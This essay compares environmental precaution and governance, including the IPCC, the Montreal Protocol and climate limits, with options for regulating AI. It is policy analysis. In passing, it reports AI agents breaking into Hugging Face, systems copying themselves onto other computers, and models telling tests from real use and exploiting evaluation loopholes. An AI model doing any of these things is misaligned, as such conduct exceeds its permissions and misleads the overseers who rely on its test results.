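*Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2005) proposes the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, a narrower precautionary rule for the worst dangers. Under this rule, people who face a catastrophic risk and can't estimate its probability should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, an approach decision theorists call maximin. For irreversible harms, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends paying something now to keep the ability to prevent them later, much as an investor buys an option.

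Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, can lead to foolish choices. Suppose one technology could turn out anywhere from −5 to 10, and another from −6 to 15. Following maximin means choosing the first, giving up a possible extra gain of 5 to avoid a possible extra loss of 1. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the others, and how much people lose by avoiding it. The rule works best if the threat is credible, its worst outcome is unacceptable and people care little about the benefits they give up.

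Stopping AI in general would fail that last condition, since Sunstein expects extraordinary gains from it in health, safety and wealth. He also warns that earlier writers used maximin to argue against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look "badly out of date".

Officials who know roughly what is at stake can sometimes decide whether to take a precaution without knowing the precise probability of a disaster. A precaution that costs C is worth taking against a loss of L if it reduces the probability of that loss by more than C/L. Tests that cost $1 billion would be worthwhile against a $10 trillion disaster if they reduced its probability by more than one in 10,000. The hard part is judging whether the tests would reduce it by that much.

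Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who write about evolvable AI, want to apply the precautionary principle to AI. According to Boudry, their most general argument is that serious experts share similar intuitions about possible catastrophe. Boudry questions whether expertise in machine learning qualifies anyone to say what an AI would want. But he grants that if the experts are right, even the promise of immortality would not justify gambling with civilization.

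The three also compare AI with new animal diseases. They say that before COVID-19, scientists already knew all the conceivable routes by which such diseases could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route, and expects feral AI to be just as hard to predict. He is probably right, but a rule can reduce a danger without blocking every route. Boudry accepts this when he calls a ban on markets selling exotic animals sensible.

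Their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents is much easier to defend than a general appeal to precaution. It fits Sunstein's conditions well, because experiments have made the threat credible and few people would lose much from a ban. It also fits Taleb and colleagues' preference for removing a source of danger over adding something to fight it, since the addition may have dangers of its own. The well-behaved AI on which Boudry relies would be such an addition.

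### Which technologies share the features of ecological harm?

Precaution suited environmental problems because pollutants and introduced species can travel far from where people release them, and the damage can be permanent and may take years to appear. Trial and error usually works better when harm is local, appears quickly and is easy to repair, because people can learn from their mistakes without doing much damage.

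| Technology | Does it spread unaided? | Can people undo the release? | Could harm appear late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Fallout drifts but does not multiply | Partly, over decades | Yes, as cancer |
| Nanoparticles | They drift but do not multiply | They can stop production but not collect what has escaped | Yes |
| Modified crops | A little, by pollen and seed | Mostly | Possibly |
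| Global gene drives | Yes | Perhaps, with a second drive | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes, if they can live outdoors | Probably not | Possibly |
| AI on a company's own computers | No | Usually within days | Yes, for example as lost trust |
| Self-copying AI agents | Yes, if they can obtain computers | Unknown | Yes, if they hide |

The strong form is easiest to justify for mirror bacteria and global gene drives, which could multiply in the wild after a single release. For nanoparticles, the main reason for caution is that harm can appear late. In 2008 researchers found that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos, which can take decades to cause cancer in people. This finding is a good reason to test long, thin particles before selling them, but it is little evidence about the round ones in many sunscreens.

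AI systems vary widely in how much control developers keep after release. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on limited information or wait for data that may come too late. They suggest making society less vulnerable and limiting how far harm can spread, which would help even if nobody can estimate the odds of harm. These measures and close monitoring may be enough for a service that its developer can switch off. The argument for requiring developers to show that a model is safe before release is stronger for downloadable models, because developers can't control a model after publishing its weights.

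## Environmental panels, treaties and limits as models for governing AI

If developers must show that a model is safe before releasing it, someone has to judge their evidence. Governments also have to agree on how much risk to allow and what to do about countries that allow more. Environmental policy has ways to do these jobs. A scientific panel advises governments on the climate, a treaty has nearly ended production of the gases that destroy ozone, and governments have set numerical limits on warming. People have built or proposed an AI version of each.

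### A climate panel for AI

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to tell governments what scientists know about climate change. The IPCC does no research of its own. For the physical science part of its latest assessment, 234 volunteer authors cited more than 14,000 publications and dealt with about 78,000 reviewer comments. They report probabilities in standard terms, so "very likely" always means at least 90 percent. Government delegates must then agree on every sentence of the summary.

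Governments find it hard to disown findings they have approved. In 2021 even delegates from oil-exporting countries accepted that it is "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet. But delegates can also remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut charts of emissions by countries' income from one summary, although the charts stayed in the full report. The process is also slow. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an assessment takes six or seven years, and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

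The IPCC has given countries a common set of facts, and its first report, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate convention two years later. But yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 percent since 1990, so agreement on the facts has not been enough to stop the harm.

Two bodies now do similar work for AI.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
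|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Summit at Bletchley Park, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Subject | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
| Who controls the text | Scientists write it, and governments approve the summaries | An independent writing team | 40 experts, who need only agree broadly |
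| Pace | Six or seven years | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs on urgent topics |
| Latest major output | Synthesis report, March 2023 | Second report, February 2026 | First report, July 2026, and a brief in September |

Neither AI body needs governments to approve its text. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations comment on drafts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the writing team decides which comments to accept. The report makes no policy recommendations. Partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work, the 2026 edition drops bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two are less independent of each other than they might look.

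The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, less than four months after its first meeting. The report's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's abilities. In September the panel published a brief on that summer's break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The panel thinks all three were present in this incident.

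The announcement concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a lot to infer from the breach, since the panel's first explanation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. But the panel also says agents have pursued unintended goals elsewhere, and it avoids predicting a severe loss of control.

A panel that worked like the IPCC could not have responded within months. Briefs make that speed possible, but they get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and a government that dislikes a brief can say it never agreed to it. The proposal in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) would have added a council of 40 member states. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role of this kind, but richer countries strongly opposed it.

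Keeping governments out does not guarantee that the panel is independent. Oweke points out that four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and that the founding resolution did not say how the panel should make its rules of procedure. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel has not made clear how it secures its independence. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, according to the UN's *FAQ*, but disclosing a conflict does not remove it.

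Even a yearly report may be too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave this as their reason for publishing updates between editions. METR's recent measurements imply that the length of task models can complete grows tenfold a year. At that rate, six-month-old evidence describes models that could handle tasks only about a third as long as current models can.

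The most important thing the AI panels lack is independent access to evidence. Climate scientists have measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958 without needing permission from oil companies. Researchers studying how the most capable AI systems behave usually need the developer's permission, and the developer can withhold the findings from the public, as Anthropic did with much of METR's most informative evidence. A panel that relies on published work can't assess that evidence. A legal right to see companies' test results and incident records would probably help the AI panels more than adopting the IPCC's approval procedure would.

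### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray. They calculated that the gases would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Twenty-eight months later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required countries to halve their use of CFCs and now requires them to stop. Every UN member has joined, and together they have phased out about 99 percent of the substances the treaty controls. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

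One reason for this success is that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter. The most capable AI models also come from a few producers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. But anyone who downloads a model can copy it, which was not possible with a canister of CFCs. A treaty among a few AI producers could therefore control new models much better than ones they had already published.

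Substitutes also helped, though people often exaggerate how ready they were in 1987. DuPont had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it a few years later. The treaty assured companies that there would be a market. Chemists could then keep the useful property, cooling, while removing most of the harm. Some early substitutes contained hydrogen, which made most of the gas break down before it reached the ozone layer, and later ones contained no chlorine. (The later ones turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.)

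It is easy to imagine substitutes for some dangerous kinds of AI. A business that wants a thousand agents can start them itself, so it doesn't need agents that copy themselves without permission. A substitute for highly capable AI in general is much harder to find. The same ability to find software flaws makes a model valuable to defenders and dangerous in the hands of criminals, and nobody has found a way to remove only the danger. Specialized systems, such as programs that predict protein shapes, could replace general ones for some purposes, but many customers pay for generality.

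The treaty's trade measures gave countries a reason to join. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, then stopped selling to them, and also restricted imports of products such as refrigerators that contained the gases. Suppose that complying costs a country c, losing all its trade in these goods would cost t, and members make up a share s of the market. The country gains by joining when

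ts > c.

If c is 4 and t is 10, countries gain by joining once members make up more than 40 percent of the market. Cooperation then has its own tipping point, past which each new member gives the countries still outside more reason to join.

A treaty on AI could use advanced chips in this way, because only a few countries control essential steps in making them. Members could sell chips only to countries that accepted the treaty's rules. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, but mainly to stay ahead of a rival, so China can't end the restrictions by agreeing to safety rules. Chips are also the only part of the AI trade that customs officers can inspect, since models can be sent across borders as files.

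Members of the Montreal Protocol can check one another's compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. No instrument can detect a secret AI training run from another continent with similar confidence. Inspectors might identify large data centres by their size and power use, but they would need access to the machines or their records to know what the chips were computing.

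The treaty also had an unusual economic advantage. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would bring Americans benefits worth about 170 times its cost, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, and that the benefits would be about 65 times the cost even if no other country acted. By contrast, a country that stopped developing advanced AI on its own would give up the benefits and remain exposed to whatever others built. It could still gain from narrower measures, such as preventing theft from its own laboratories, so those may be a better place to start than a general halt.

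Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, worries that treaties are too slow for AI. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole, which was fast for diplomacy. But if the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept growing at the latest rate METR has measured, it would increase more than 200-fold in that time. Governments could reduce this problem by negotiating a framework first and leaving the technical limits to a body that can revise them.

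### Can governments draw a line?

Climate policy has a usable limit because physics links the amount of carbon dioxide that people emit to the resulting warming. If E is the total released over time, in billions of tonnes, then the IPCC's best estimate of the warming it causes, in degrees Celsius, is roughly

ΔT = 0.45 × E/1,000.

People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, including emissions from clearing land, and this adds around 0.02°C of warming each year. Governments that want to stay below a given temperature can work out how much more carbon dioxide can be emitted and argue about how to share that amount. The planetary boundaries also rely on measurable quantities.

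Good measurement doesn't ensure that countries will respect a limit. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries accepted binding targets, but the United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target, with no penalty for missing it. More countries take part as a result, but their combined targets are too weak to keep warming within the agreed limit.

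People have proposed two main kinds of limit for AI. A red line prohibits something outright, and a capability threshold requires extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. The table compares these with two limits that governments have already adopted.

| Limit | What people measure | Who chooses it | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris temperature goal | Average global temperature | Governments | No penalty |
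| EU threshold for systemic risk | Operations used in training | Legislators | The developer must assess and reduce risks |
| Red line on unapproved self-copying | Whether a system can copy itself | Proposed by scientists | Nothing agreed |
| Company capability threshold | Results of the company's tests | The company | The company adds safeguards or delays release |

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed five red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Experiments have since shown AI systems breaking into other computers and copying themselves, so by a literal reading developers have already crossed that line. Another would prohibit AI systems from carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. The Hugging Face breach came close to crossing it, but nobody was responsible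 for deciding whether the damage was serious enough.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, a journalist who now co-chairs the UN panel, announced the call at the General Assembly. The panel reports to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss such limits, but the Dialogue has no power to regulate. Red lines work best as law when they prohibit a particular use. Since February 2025 the EU has banned several uses of AI, including building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures online. A court doesn't need to know how capable a company's software is to decide whether the company did this.

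Capability thresholds are more common in practice. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of these frameworks are voluntary. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make a biological weapon. The thresholds therefore changed what companies did, but companies choose their own limits and can move them, as countries can under the Paris Agreement. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

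The tests may also be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Scientists who measure carbon dioxide don't have this problem. AI limits lack a measure that stays accurate as models change and an independent body to apply it, and until both exist, people will trust a precise number more than they should.

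### Acting before the evidence is complete

Even with a good measure, regulators would have to decide how much evidence to wait for. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, draw principles for this decision from research on complex systems, including the climate and epidemics. These systems have many interacting parts, small failures in them can cascade, and nobody can reliably predict how the whole will behave from the parts alone. Kolt et al. want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, to revise rules as conditions change, and to act on less evidence when a danger could spread quickly.

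They argue for acting early because delay can multiply the damage, while the cost of a precaution often grows steadily. Suppose a flaw in a trading program does $1 million of damage and the total doubles every week, while extra safeguards cost $5 million a week. After ten weeks, the damage is about $1 billion and the safeguards have cost $50 million. If the damage grew by $1 million a week instead, it would reach only $11 million, and waiting for better evidence would be cheaper.

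Regulators may not know at the start which kind of danger they face. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system connects to other systems, which people can often check in advance. This seems sensible, since a flaw in a program that controls one greenhouse is less urgent than the same flaw in one that controls a power grid. Kolt and colleagues also compare early action on AI to closing borders before a disease arrives, but that example also shows that precautions can have serious drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench a measure that doesn't work.

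Kolt and colleagues borrow their second principle from environmental management, in which officials monitor policies and revise them. They find some of this flexibility in existing AI rules. The EU can amend parts of its AI Act without rewriting the whole law, and the American standards agency NIST calls its guidelines on AI risk a "living document". Their list also includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Rules that are easy to revise can also be easy to abolish, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

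Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on substances already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, and the new limits bind all members without another round of ratification. Expert panels must report at least every four years. An AI treaty could copy this procedure with much shorter intervals.

Under the third principle, Kolt and colleagues would let regulators change safety standards after worrying interim test results. They don't say how worrying the results must be. They compare the sudden appearance of new abilities in AI models to water freezing, which suggests that regulators may get no warning. But a smooth improvement can look sudden when a task has many steps. If a model completes each of ten steps correctly 80 percent of the time, it finishes the whole task only 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). At 95 percent per step, it finishes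 60 percent of the time. Regulators who tracked the separate steps would see the danger coming, so interim results may be more useful than the comparison with freezing implies.

### How comparisons steer policy

Matthijs Maas's review of AI metaphors for the Institute for Law & AI lists 55 ways of describing AI, from "brain" and "tool" to "environmental pollutant" and "societal pollutant". Maas argues that such descriptions affect which technologies people build, what researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies officials consider, and how courts apply the law. For example, the American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and Maas thinks this contributed to the creation of US Cyber Command. That is plausible, but the military might have created the command anyway because foreign hackers were attacking its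 networks.

Maas also says that comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops significantly influenced early debates about nanotechnology. The two comparisons raised different concerns. The asbestos comparison raised the question of whether long, thin particles cause scarring, which toxicologists investigated by testing carbon nanotubes on mice. It also worried insurers, who had paid enormous claims decades after workers breathed in asbestos fibres.

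The comparison with modified crops was mostly about public opinion. Many European scientists and officials believed that people had rejected the crops because companies introduced them without consulting anyone, so governments paid for early public discussions of nanotechnology. The Dutch philosopher of science Arie Rip described a "nanophobia-phobia" among nanotechnologists, an exaggerated fear that the public would panic. No large backlash came. In a 2004 British survey, only 29 percent of people had heard of nanotechnology. The discussions may have helped prevent a backlash, but the asbestos comparison was more useful because it gave researchers a physical cause to test.

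The best-known experiment on metaphors and policy dates from 2011. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city. The report described crime as a "beast" ravaging the city for some readers and as a "virus" for others, with the same crime statistics. In a version that changed only that one word, 71 percent of those who read "beast" proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police, compared with 54 percent of those who read "virus". Most participants said the statistics had influenced them, and very few mentioned the metaphor.

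A difference of 17 percentage points is large for one word, though a majority in both groups still wanted enforcement. Later results are mixed. In 2014, Gerard Steen and two colleagues published four follow-up experiments that included a version of the report with no metaphor. They found no effect from the metaphor, although reading about crime made people favour enforcement more whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about the possible measures had changed since their first studies, and reported the effect again in experiments that allowed for this. A 2002 review of experiments on metaphor and persuasion, by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard, found an average correlation of only 0.07 between using a metaphor and changing attitudes, so metaphors explained about half a percent of the variation.

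Reading a metaphor once therefore probably has a small effect at most. The influence could be larger when officials build a metaphor into a law or an agency's duties, but experiments with short texts can't measure that.

Definitions that sound neutral can also influence policy. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel defines AI as systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who design and train them. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this omission into their own rules. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel blames harm on "design and deployment decisions" elsewhere in its report, so a careful reader would not conclude that nobody is responsible.

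Describing AI as a pollutant avoids this problem, because pollution has a polluter who can be made to pay. Making Science Public's *Hunting for AI metaphors* collects several examples, including the linguist Emily Bender's description of AI text as an oil spill in the information ecosystem. The comparison partly fits, since false text can stay online for years, and Kolt and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on other models' output became worse. Rich Felker, also in the collection, compares AI companies to the fossil fuel industry because they use up a store of human writing built over centuries. This is less accurate, since copying a book doesn't use it up as burning coal does. The store would shrink only if people wrote less because AI had taken their readers or their income.

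The pollution metaphor also suggests remedies, such as a tax on emissions or a duty to clean up. Both would require officials to tell AI text from human text, which is still difficult, and to decide which AI text does harm. Unlike spilled oil, AI text can be useful, and a tax on every page that AI writes would fall on a useful translation as heavily as on a fake review.
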